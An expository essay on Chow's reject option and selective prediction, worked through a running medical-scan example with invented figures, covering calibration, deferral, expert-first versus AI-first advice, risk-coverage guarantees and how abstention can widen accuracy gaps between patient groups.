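# Chow's reject option as a model for AI advisors that withhold advice

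## What it means for an AI advisor to abstain

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most classifiers answer every case, even when the answer is little better than a guess. A reject option lets a classifier return no answer, at a stated penalty. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for using this option, which weighs the chance of an error against the penalty for rejecting the case. Researchers have since built on this idea with many methods that pair a predictor with a rule for when it answers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) calls this whole family of methods selective prediction.

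Chow's classifier worked alone, whereas an AI advisor makes recommendations to an expert, such as a radiologist, who makes every final decision and spends time on advice that conflicts with their own view. Designers now want such advisors to withhold some of their advice too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) defines an abstention policy as whatever determines when, and on which cases, the AI gives no advice. It distinguishes the policy from what users learn about it and how they experience it. Chow's rule is an obvious candidate for the policy, but whether it fits depends on what happens to a case when the AI abstains.

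One example will serve throughout. A specialist has 1,000 medical scans to read, each with a yes/no question: does it show disease? Unaided, the specialist gets 900 right. An AI can read the same scans. (All the figures in the example are invented, for easy arithmetic.)

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

For each scan, the AI gives an answer and a confidence *p*, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If it answers "no disease" with a confidence of 0.95, then by the AI's estimate about 19 in 20 such answers are correct.

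Calibration is the agreement between such claims and the facts. Take 100 scans on which the AI's confidence was 0.9. If 90 of the answers are right, the AI is calibrated at that level; if only 75 are, it is overconfident. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, stress that the result depends on which cases one averages over, and a coarse group makes the test very easy to pass. An AI that gave a confidence of 0.9 on all 1,000 scans and got 900 right would be calibrated in this weak sense. Its confidence would still be useless for deciding when to stay silent, because it would be the same for every scan.

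Suppose an AI advisor is given 1,000 scans and answers only when its confidence clears a threshold. If it answers on 800 of them, its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 80%. If 40 of those 800 answers are wrong, its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if answers with higher confidence are more often correct, also lowers selective risk.

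A designer can choose a point on that trade-off by setting either costs or a target. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls the first approach learning to reject, in which the designer specifies the costs of errors and rejections, and these determine the coverage. It calls the second selective prediction, using the term more narrowly than Bondi does. Here the designer either fixes the coverage and minimises the risk, or fixes a tolerable risk and maximises the coverage. A hospital that requires the AI to handle 80% of the scans has set a target, while one that considers a missed tumour as bad as fifty unnecessary reviews has set the kind of costs that Chow's rule needs.

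*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives two reasons for a model to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. Diseased and healthy tissue can look alike on a scan, and if the image lacks the information that would separate them, more training data will not help. A scan is novel if it is unlike anything the model has processed before, as may happen when the machine is faulty or the training data included no patients of that kind. The model then has little basis for any answer. A confidence threshold suits ambiguous cases best, so a designer may want a separate check for novelty that measures how far the scan lies from the training data.

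An abstention is also different from a "no", because an AI that abstains hasn't answered either way. Many radiology tools mark suspicious spots on an image, so people naturally read an unmarked scan as one where the software found nothing. An unmarked scan is therefore a "no", which may be wrong, rather than an abstention.

### Who decides when the AI gives no answer

With a plain reject option, the classifier decides 800 of the scans and rejects the other 200. The model doesn't specify what happens to the rejected scans. The hospital might repeat them or send them to a committee. The designer assigns the same penalty to every rejection, whatever happens next. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, identify this constant penalty as the assumption behind the framework. If one rejection counts a tenth as much as one wrong decision, the 200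 rejections count as much as 20 wrong decisions. Adding the classifier's 40 actual errors gives a total penalty equal to 60 wrong decisions. This calculation doesn't depend on how good the hospital's specialists are.

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a human, who sometimes gets them wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates why the human's errors matter with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so a rule that looks only at its confidence would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its doubts. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should pass cases on more often than its own uncertainty would suggest. The paper also proves that deferral is equivalent to a reject option with a fixed penalty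 for abstaining in one special case, when the human's expected loss is the same on every case and the penalty can therefore represent it accurately.

In the running example, the 200 scans that the AI abstains on are hard for everybody, and the specialist gets 160 of them right. The AI and the specialist each make 40 errors, for a total of 80, compared with 100 for the specialist alone. The specialist also reads 200 scans instead of 1,000.

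*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes an arrangement of this kind, called decision referral. The system assesses mammograms automatically when it is confident and refers the rest to a radiologist. The paper simulates the scheme on past screening data, using the decisions radiologists originally made without AI for the referred cases. This assumes, as Bondi and colleagues find most work on the subject does, that people decide a case the AI has passed to them just as they would have decided it on their own.

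An AI advisor gives its answers to a specialist, who decides all 1,000 scans. Nalisnick and colleagues call this workflow assistance, as opposed to delegation (their word for deferral), and describe it as by far the most popular way to form a human-AI team. The AI's answer, right or wrong, affects the decision only if the specialist uses it. In deferral, an abstention moves the case from the machine to the human. With an advisor, the human already has the case, so what an abstention changes depends on how much of the work the human has already done.

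### Expert first or AI first

In the expert-first order, the specialist reads the scan and reaches a judgment before seeing any advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) bases its account of advisors on this order, which it describes as common practice in high-stakes work. Its example is ClearRead Xray, a product that offers diagnostic advice after the physician has first interpreted the image. If the AI withholds its advice, the specialist's judgment becomes the final decision, and the paper's model treats withholding as equivalent to recommending whatever the expert already thinks.

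In the AI-first order, the specialist sees the recommendation before starting the task. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a user who sees an answer with its confidence and then either accepts it or ignores it and solves the task personally. The AI in their model never abstains, but when its recommendation is too doubtful to use, the user still has the whole task to do, just as if it had abstained.

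Radiology has its own names for these workflows. For software that marks possible abnormalities on images, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes a second-reader design, in which the output appears immediately after a conventional reading, and a concurrent design, in which it is available at any time during the reading. Second reading is the expert-first order. Concurrent reading can follow either order, since one radiologist may look at the marks straight away and another may study the image first. A guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, adds the AI as first reader, where the radiologist only checks the AI's results. This is the purest AI-first order, and regulators had not yet licensed it for clinical work when the guide appeared. The other two designs both remain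 in use. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of lung-nodule detection, of which five used second reading and three used concurrent reading.

| Arrangement | Who decides when the AI answers | What happens when the AI abstains | What the abstention costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | The AI | The case goes aside | A fixed price |
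| Deferral | The AI | A human decides the case | The human's work and possible error |
| AI advisor, expert first | The expert | The expert's earlier judgment stands | No extra work; an error may go uncorrected |
| AI advisor, AI first | The expert | The expert does the task from the start | The expert's work and possible error |

Each order requires a different kind of effort from the expert. The solving cost, λ, is the time and effort a human spends deciding a case without an AI answer. The reconciliation cost, α, is the time and effort the expert spends weighing one piece of advice that contradicts a judgment already formed. Both are easier to compare with the harm of a wrong decision when expressed as fractions of that harm. Suppose the hospital regards a wrong decision as equal to 100 minutes of the specialist's time, a figure far too low for a real hospital but easy to divide by. If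 reading a scan from scratch takes ten minutes, λ is 0.1. If resolving a contradiction takes five minutes, α is 0.05.

A contradiction can take time to resolve even when the specialist has just studied the scan. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compare a one-step workflow, in which the AI's output is on screen from the start, with a two-step workflow, in which radiologists record provisional findings before they see it. They argue from psychology that reopening a finished analysis resembles recovering from an interruption, because the reader has to return to the case with new information. People also find it hard to reverse a decision. These points don't determine the size of α, which may differ a good deal between workplaces.

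### Why only a contradiction can change the decision

In the expert-first order, the specialist judges all 1,000 scans before the AI offers advice on its 800. The advice matches the specialist's judgment on 720 of them. Because the only possible answers are yes and no, the specialist records the same decision on these scans whether they accept the advice or ignore it. The specialist and the AI are both right in 710 of these cases and both wrong in the other ten, where the advice does not correct the error. Agreement might still make the specialist more confident or less inclined to ask a colleague.

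That leaves 80 contradictions. Because these are yes/no decisions, exactly one side is right in each. Suppose the AI is right in 50 and the specialist in 30. A specialist who adopted all 80 recommendations would correct 50 errors and introduce 30, reducing the total from 100 wrong decisions to 80. One who adopted none would stay at 100. Only a specialist who could tell which recommendations were right would get down to 50. In each case, the specialist spends 400 minutes weighing the advice, the equivalent of four wrong decisions. This is why Wolczynski and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, penalize advice only where it contradicts the expert, which is also the only place it can improve the decision.

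In the AI-first order, the specialist has made no earlier judgment for the AI to contradict, so the AI's advice has to be compared with what the specialist would have concluded alone. By that measure, the 720 matching answers still change no decisions, but each one the specialist accepts without a full reading saves up to ten minutes. These answers were worthless in the expert-first order, but may now be most of the reason for having the AI.

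Now let the hospital make the AI more cautious, so that it falls silent on another 100 scans. In the AI-first order the specialist has 100 more scans to read from scratch, which takes 1,000 minutes. In the expert-first order the specialist has read them already. If the AI would have contradicted the specialist on ten of them, its silence saves 50 minutes. The AI and the scans are the same in both cases, and so is the threshold, yet the extra silence costs time in one order and saves it in the other. (The effect on errors is a separate matter, and it may point either way.)

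Chow's rule requires the probability that the classifier is wrong and a fixed penalty for rejecting a case. When an AI advises an expert, its mistake becomes the team's mistake only if the expert adopts it, and the penalty for withholding advice depends on whether the expert has already done the work. Chow's rule was made for a classifier that decides alone, so it may not be suitable for deciding when an advisor should withhold advice.

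## Setting a rejection threshold with Chow's rule

Businesses in the 1950s wanted to process cheques and other paperwork automatically. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, described a machine that could read the printed characters in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). A read head turns each numeral, printed in magnetic ink, into an electrical signal, and the machine works out which character most probably produced it. Poor printing and equipment noise distort the signal, so a damaged 3 may look much like an 8. The machine can then either name the most likely character or reject the printed one as unreadable. Chow returned to the problem at IBM in the 1970 paper, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

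A rejected character goes for a second scan or a manual inspection. *Techniques for Highly Accurate Optical Recognition of Handwritten Characters* (Zheng et al., 2012) describes the same arrangement on a much larger scale in China's sixth national census, where software read the scanned forms and people checked only the results it flagged as doubtful. In both cases, nobody has looked at the character before the machine rejects it. A clerk probably needs about the same few seconds for each one, so a single penalty per rejection describes the work fairly well.

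### Comparing the cost of an answer with the cost of a rejection

Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of *c*. If the machine answers, it should choose the most probable class, since any other is more likely to be wrong. If that class has probability *p*, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, which is also its expected loss. Rejecting always has a loss of *c*, so the machine should answer if 1 − *p* is at most *c* and reject otherwise. With *c* = 0.2, it answers when *p* is at least 0.8.

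The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases, and rejecting one case doesn't affect the next, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the expected total, which completes the proof. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) generalizes the rule to any measure of loss: a case is rejected once the expected loss from answering it reaches *c*.

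Chow's 1970 paper converts real costs, in minutes or money, to *c* by dividing the extra cost of a rejection over a right answer by the extra cost of a wrong answer over a right one. At the running example's rate of 100 minutes per wrong decision, a rejected scan that takes 20 minutes to deal with gives a *c* of 0.2. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply the rule to measurements in quantum physics, where the threshold also depends on the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

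Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, suggest that in medicine the loss assigned to a rejection should account for additional tests and perhaps a delay in treatment. They also point out that *c* is the highest chance of error one will tolerate on a single case. A hospital that sets *c* at 0.2 therefore lets the machine answer when it has nearly a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If that seems reckless, the hospital has probably set the loss for an error too low.

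### Why a price above one half never triggers a rejection

With two classes, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the machine's chance of error is never more than 0.5, even on an uninformative scan. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.6 for a rejection, answering always has the lower expected penalty. The same is true for any *c* above 0.5, so the machine answers every case.

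The limit is higher when there are more classes. A guess among ten equally likely digits is wrong nine times in ten, so a machine that reads digits may have reason to reject some of them at any penalty up to 0.9. If rejections carry no penalty, the machine should answer only when it is certain. Combes and Ferrie observe that in that case one might as well reject everything without making a measurement.

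For a yes/no question, the rule can also be written in terms of the probability of disease. With *c* = 0.2, the machine answers "no" below 0.2, answers "yes" above 0.8 and rejects anything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the machine needs to know only which of these three ranges the probability falls in. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, both lead to a "yes".

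### How many errors a rejection removes

Suppose a much weaker AI than the one in the earlier example reads 1,000 scans, and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If it has to answer every scan, its average chance of error is 0.25, so it gets about 250 wrong.

If it can reject scans, and each rejection counts as 0.2 of a wrong decision, it rejects the 600 scans (60%) on which its confidence is below 0.8. On the 400 it answers, its chance of error ranges from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1, so it gets 40 wrong. That is 4% of all the scans and 10% of those it answers. The 600 rejections count as 120 wrong decisions, for a total of 160, or 0.16 per scan, compared with 0.25 without rejection.

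Rejecting the 600 scans avoids 210 wrong answers but also withholds 390 right ones. It is still worthwhile when each rejection counts as a loss of 0.2, because the 210 errors would add up to a larger loss than the 600 rejections.

The table gives the results for other thresholds, with the price of a rejection held at 0.2. The total cost is in wrong decisions.

| Reject if the chance of error exceeds | Scans rejected | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered scans | Total cost |
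|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 250 | 25% | 250 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 160 | 20% | 200 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 90 | 15% | 170 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 40 | 10% | 160 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 10 | 5% | 170 |

The total penalty is lowest when the threshold equals the penalty for a rejection, as Chow's rule requires. The table also shows the benefit of rejection shrinking, from 90 errors removed by the first 200 rejections to 30 removed by the last 200.

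In 1970, Chow found the exact relationship between *R*, the share of all cases that the machine rejects, and *E*, the share that it answers wrongly. If the designer lowers the threshold very slightly from 0.2, the machine rejects a few more cases, each with a chance of error of almost exactly 0.2, so every 100 extra rejections remove about 20 errors. At a threshold of 0.05, they would remove about five. On a graph of *E* against *R*, the slope at any point is minus the threshold *c*, or *dE/dR* = −*c*. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, which is why removing the last few errors requires so many rejections.

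Because the slope is known at every point, one can calculate the error rate from the reject rates alone. In the example, the AI would reject every scan at a threshold of 0 and 60% of them at a threshold of 0.2, and the reject rate falls in a straight line between the two. The area under that line is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Chow proved that this area always equals the total loss per case, which is the error rate plus the threshold times the reject rate. Rejections account for 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of it, which leaves an error rate of 0.04, the same 4% as before.

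Chow suggested using this result to estimate a machine's error rate from its rejections. The machine can count its own rejections, whereas someone has to check its answers by hand to count errors. Chow also suggested using the formula to test the probability model behind the machine. If the predicted error rate differs from the one people find when they check a sample, the model is wrong.

Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, extended the idea by averaging the chance of error, 1 − *p*, over cases whose true class nobody had checked. If the probabilities are right, this average estimates the error rate without rejection more precisely than counting the errors on the same number of checked cases. Each checked case contributes only a 0 or a 1, whereas the chance of error can take values in between. For the AI in the example, the variance of the averaged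 estimate is a ninth as large.

A designer can limit the number of rejections knowing only the error rate without rejection. Hellman and Raviv (1970) showed in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the reject rate can't exceed that error rate divided by *c*. Suppose a better AI would get 40 of the 1,000 scans wrong if it answered them all. If *c* is 0.2, every scan it rejects has at least a 0.2 chance of error. It can therefore reject at most 200 scans, because answering more than 200 such scans would produce more than 40 expected errors.

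Measurements on real machines have the same general shape. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) compared systems from more than 25 organisations on a test of 58,646 handwritten digits. For nearly all of them, the error rate among accepted digits fell quickly at first and then more slowly as they rejected more. Geist and Wilkinson call this inefficient, because a perfect system would reject only the digits it had misread. No rule can do that when digits are ambiguous. If a mark is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, a machine that rejects it would have read it correctly half the time.

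The systems still had plenty of room to improve. Geist read 10,000 of the digits and rejected 1.2% as ambiguous, which left an error rate of 0.35% on the rest. At the same reject rate, the best machine made more than four times as many errors. One entrant's curve was unusually steep because the entrant had deliberately submitted an impossible character for most of the digits it later rejected. This raised its error rate before any rejections and made its rejections look more effective. A steep curve can therefore reflect poor answers as well as good rejections.

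### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

So far every error has been equally harmful. Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for differences, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. An asterisk in the middle of an amount is obviously a mistake, but a 9 looks normal. For each possible answer, Chow's general rule takes the loss from giving that answer when a particular character is the true one, multiplies it by that character's probability, and adds up the results over all characters. It does the same for a rejection and picks the option with the lowest total.

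For a yes/no question, this leads to two thresholds. Suppose a missed disease costs 3, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.2. If the probability of disease is *x*, then:

- answering "no" costs 3*x* on average, which is less than 0.2 when *x* is below 0.067;
- answering "yes" costs 1 − *x* on average, which is less than 0.2 when *x* is above 0.8.

The machine rejects every scan with a probability of disease between 0.067 and 0.8. A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this rule. When the probability of disease is 10%, the machine is 90% sure that the patient is healthy, but it should reject the scan because answering "no" has an expected loss of 0.3. It should answer "yes" when it is only 85% sure that the patient is ill, because the expected loss is then 0.15.

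The hardest scan is now one with a 25% probability of disease, where either answer has an expected loss of 0.75. Rejection is therefore worth considering whenever its loss is below 0.75, compared with 0.5 when both errors have a loss of 1.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another way to find the two thresholds. It starts from the ROC curve, a graph of how many diseased cases a classifier catches against how many false alarms it raises as its threshold moves. The designer picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost. This is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory, but in practice it lets the designer set the thresholds from observed errors without trusting the exact probabilities.

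### Setting a price, an error limit or a minimum coverage

Many designers can't assign a loss to a rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the example of errors and rejections whose losses are measured in different physical units. Such a designer can instead limit the error rate among answered cases or set a minimum coverage.

Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the machine ranks cases by expected loss, answers those below some threshold and rejects those above it. Suppose all errors are equally bad, and a machine answers a scan with a 0.3 chance of error but rejects one with a 0.1 chance. If it swapped the two, it would answer just as many scans and make fewer errors on average. The best rule therefore allows no such improvement, whatever target the designer has chosen.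 Chow proved part of this in 1957 by showing that the rule for the lowest cost can also give the fewest errors for a fixed reject rate. Franc and colleagues extend the result to a limit on the error rate among answered cases, and to any kind of loss.

In the example, a rejection penalty of 0.2, an error limit of 10% and a minimum coverage of 40% each give a threshold of 0.2. The 10% limit applies to the average chance of error, so rejecting every scan with more than a 10% chance of error would be too strict. The AI is nearly certain on many scans, so it can accept others with a chance of error as high as 20% and still meet the limit.

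The three approaches can come apart when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the hospital adds 1,000 scans so easy that the AI never gets them wrong:

- With a price of 0.2, nothing changes for the original scans. The AI still rejects those with more than a 0.2 chance of error.
- With an error limit of 10%, the threshold rises to about 0.43. The easy scans pull the average down so far that the AI can answer hard scans on which it has a 43% chance of being wrong.
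- With a minimum coverage of 40%, the AI has to answer 800 of the 2,000 scans. It can do that with easy scans alone and reject all the hard ones.

A patient with the same difficult scan would be treated very differently under these three policies. An error limit or a coverage target also implies a view of how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong decision, even if nobody has considered it. An AI with a threshold of 0.43 acts as though a rejection were almost half as bad as a wrong decision. It makes sense to work out the implied threshold before adopting a target, and to ask whether the hospital would accept that weighting.

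Ties cause a smaller complication. Chow's 1970 paper includes an example in which three eighths of the patterns are ambiguous, all with the same one-in-three chance of error, so a threshold can only reject all of them or none. To reject exactly 10% of all patterns, the machine would have to choose among the ambiguous ones at random, and Franc and colleagues include such random choices in their general rule. A designer who sets a penalty for rejection, rather than a target rejection rate, never needs them, because when answering and rejecting carry the same expected penalty, either will do.

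### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes the machine has the true probability of each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. Any trained classifier, including an AI advisor, has this problem.

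The designer also has to know the cost of a rejection in advance, and a single threshold works only if that cost is the same for every case. The second condition is fairly easy to relax in theory. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own cost, so the machine compares its chance of error with the cost of rejecting that case. For an AI advisor, the cost of silence is neither known in advance nor constant, because it depends on whether the specialist has already read the scan and, if not, on how long the scan takes to read.

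Finally, the proof assumes that nobody behaves differently because the machine has rejected a case. A clerk who types in a smudged digit simply reads the cheque, and the cost of a rejection already includes that work. The cost of an answer is also fixed, since the machine's reading takes effect without review. This assumption also fails for an AI advisor. A specialist can overrule its answers, and may study a scan more carefully when the AI withholds advice, or less carefully if that seems to mean nothing is wrong.

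## Rejecting when the probabilities are only estimates

The builder of a medical classifier doesn't know the true probability that a particular scan shows disease, and has only a trained model's estimate. A neural network usually ends with a softmax, which converts its raw scores into positive numbers, one for each class, that add up to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, take the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence. Their method only needs this number to rank the cases correctly. Chow's rule compares the number with a cost, so the number also has to be accurate, and the softmax does not ensure that nine in ten answers are right when the confidence is 0.9.

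The builder can use the estimates in Chow's rule anyway, train a model to reject as well as to classify, or pick a threshold by testing the model on labelled cases it wasn't trained on.

### Putting estimated confidence into Chow's rule

The weaker AI in the earlier example has a chance of error that ranges evenly from 0 to 0.5. With accurate probabilities and each rejection counted as 0.2 of a wrong decision, its total loss was equivalent to 160 wrong decisions. If the AI is overconfident and reports only half its true chance of error, it answers whenever the reported figure is at most 0.2, which means whenever the true figure is at most 0.4. It then rejects only 200 scans and gets 160 wrong, so the total loss rises to 200. The reported figures would also lead the hospital to expect errors in 10% of the answers, when the real share is 20%.

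This AI still ranks the scans correctly, so the problem is easy to fix. Rejecting every scan with a reported chance of error above 0.1 gives exactly the rejections Chow's rule would make with the true probabilities. In practice, the builder would compare the AI's reported confidence with its actual results on labelled scans and correct the reported figures.

No correction of this kind helps if the ranking is poor, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scans. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence measures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was the network's softmax output, and the other was based on how much the output varied over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. When the network classified only the 60% of photographs with the highest confidence, its error rate was 10% with the softmax ranking and more than 20%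 with the other.

### Training the model to reject

A model trained to answer every case uses part of its capacity on cases it will later reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv think it reasonable to assume that the best results require training the predictor and the rejector together, although their own method adds a rejector to an already trained network.

In joint training, minimizing Chow's loss directly takes too much computation, so builders use a smoother substitute. The substitute has to lead to the same decisions as Chow's rule once there is enough data. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* reviews attempts to train a separate predictor and rejector in this way. For two classes, theory supports only a few substitutes. For more than two, earlier researchers found that the method loses its theoretical support and that ordinary softmax confidence can beat it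 in practice.

The paper proposes a way round this that never estimates a probability. With *c* = 0.2 and a yes/no question, the builder trains two ordinary classifiers:

- A strict one, for which a false alarm costs 0.8 and a missed disease 0.2. It should answer "yes" only when the probability of disease is above 0.8.
- A lenient one, with the two costs swapped. It should answer "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.2.

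If both give the same answer, the system returns it; otherwise, it rejects the scan. With perfect training, this procedure is Chow's rule.

With imperfect training, the strict classifier may classify a scan as positive when the lenient one classifies it as negative, which is contradictory. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* presents a method that prevents this by training a single classifier on two copies of the data, with different error costs in each, so that the two boundaries can't cross.

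These methods build the penalty for a rejection into the training. A hospital that later changes the penalty to 0.1 has to retrain the model, whereas with a separate confidence score it only has to move the threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

A builder who wants to choose a threshold from data needs to know what each one would achieve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study this as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers case *x* and 0 if it abstains, and let *ℓ*(*x*) be the loss from its answer. Then

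coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[*ℓ*(*x*) *g*(*x*)] / coverage

where E is the average over all the cases the system might meet. The risk-coverage curve gives the selective risk at each level of coverage.

To draw the curve, the builder sorts labelled cases from most to least confident, goes down the list and calculates at each case the share of answers so far that are wrong. For the weaker AI, the curve is a straight line that rises to 25% at full coverage. Chow's curve of errors against rejections contains the same information, but Chow divided the errors by the total number of cases instead of the number answered.

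The overconfident AI has the same curve, because halving all the reported chances of error doesn't change their order. A risk-coverage curve is therefore good for comparing two confidence measures, but it doesn't measure whether either is calibrated.

El-Yaniv and Wiener focused on the end of the curve where the risk is zero. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that the right classification rule is on a known list. A system can then keep every rule that fits the training data and answer only when all of them agree. It never makes a mistake, since the right rule is always among those that remain. If the list is finite, coverage approaches 100% as the training data grow. If the list is infinite, this coverage guarantee can fail completely, and even with rules that separate the classes with a straight line, a system that must never err sometimes has to reject everything. Ambiguous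 scans violate the assumptions, so a hospital has to accept some risk and measure it.

### What a set of test cases can guarantee

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold in advance and tests the AI on fresh labelled scans. The AI answers 300 of them and gets every one right. Its selective risk may still be above zero, because an AI that occasionally errs can get 300 scans right by chance. If the true risk were 2%, the chance of 300 right answers would be 0.98 to the power of 300, or about 0.2%. If it were 1%, the chance would be about 5%. A risk above 1% would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the risk.

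One error in 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%. Three errors in 300 raise it to about 2.6%, although the observed error rate is only 1%.

The calculation is valid only if the hospital chose the threshold before seeing the results. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with no errors may simply have found the luckiest. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. The user sets a target for the selective risk and a small probability *δ* that the guarantee will fail. The method then runs as follows:

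1. Sort the *m* labelled cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Calculate the upper bound on selective risk at that threshold.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time, for about log₂ *m* steps.

The method divides *δ* equally among its steps. With 400 labelled scans there are nine steps, so if *δ* is 5%, each step gets about 0.56%. If there are no errors on 300 answered scans, the upper bound on the risk is then 1.7% instead of 1%. In return, the hospital can be 95% sure that the true risk is within its bound at every threshold the method tried, including the one it chose.

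Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that got about 6.5% wrong when it answered for every photograph. They used about 5,000 photographs to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, and set *δ* at 0.001. With a target error rate of 5%, the network answered for 96% of the new photographs and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered for 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong.

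The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, which is its main advantage over using estimated probabilities in Chow's rule. A bad confidence score only makes the method reject more cases or return a bound well above the target. But a risk target has the weakness described earlier, that adding easy cases lets the system answer harder ones.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. If the hospital buys a new scanner, a guarantee based on 300 answers without an error on the old scanner's images no longer holds. The model's confidence may not reflect the change. A softmax divides a total probability of 1 between "disease" and "no disease" even for an image of the wrong part of the body, and it may assign nearly all of it to one answer. A confidence threshold therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

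Even on familiar cases, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. If 15 of the 300 answered scans came from patients with a rare condition, getting all 15 right rules out only error rates above about 18% for those patients.

### When one threshold treats cases unequally

Estimation errors are often worse for one answer than for another. Suppose the AI's confidence is accurate when it answers "yes", but it reports half the true chance of error when it answers "no". If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8, it will answer "no" on scans where the true chance of error is as high as 40%, while withholding "yes" on scans where it is 21%. Withholding some of the doubtful "no" answers and giving the same number of these "yes" answers instead would reduce errors without changing the coverage.

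*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each class to address this, and reports an improvement over Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. In the example, the hospital would require a confidence of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". Earlier, two thresholds were necessary because a missed disease was worse than a false alarm. Here the two errors are equally bad, and the second threshold only compensates for errors in the estimates.

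Separate thresholds for each answer don't help when the confidence is wrong for a group of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube. The diagnosis matters most for these patients, since many of them may not have been treated.

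Rejection can make this worse. Suppose 900 scans come from common cases and 100 from a group like this one, and the AI rejects the 300 scans on which its confidence is lowest:

| | Right, answering everything | Scans rejected | Right, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 810 of 900 (90%) | 280 | 600 of 620 (97%) |
| Unusual group | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 | 45 of 80 (56%) |
| All scans | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 300 | 645 of 700 (92%) |

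Overall accuracy rises by five percentage points, but accuracy for the unusual group falls. In the common cases, low-confidence answers are usually wrong, so rejecting them removes errors. In the unusual group, the AI is confident when it is wrong, so rejection mostly removes right answers.

Jones and colleagues found such patterns in real data. They trained standard models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and in each one average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. The group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained much less. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs,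 the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

Models trained to do about equally well on every group mostly avoided the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires a group label for each case, which hospitals may not have recorded. Where they have, a separate risk-coverage curve for each group is worth drawing, because the overall curve for the 1,000 scans above would look like a success.

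### Why language models guess

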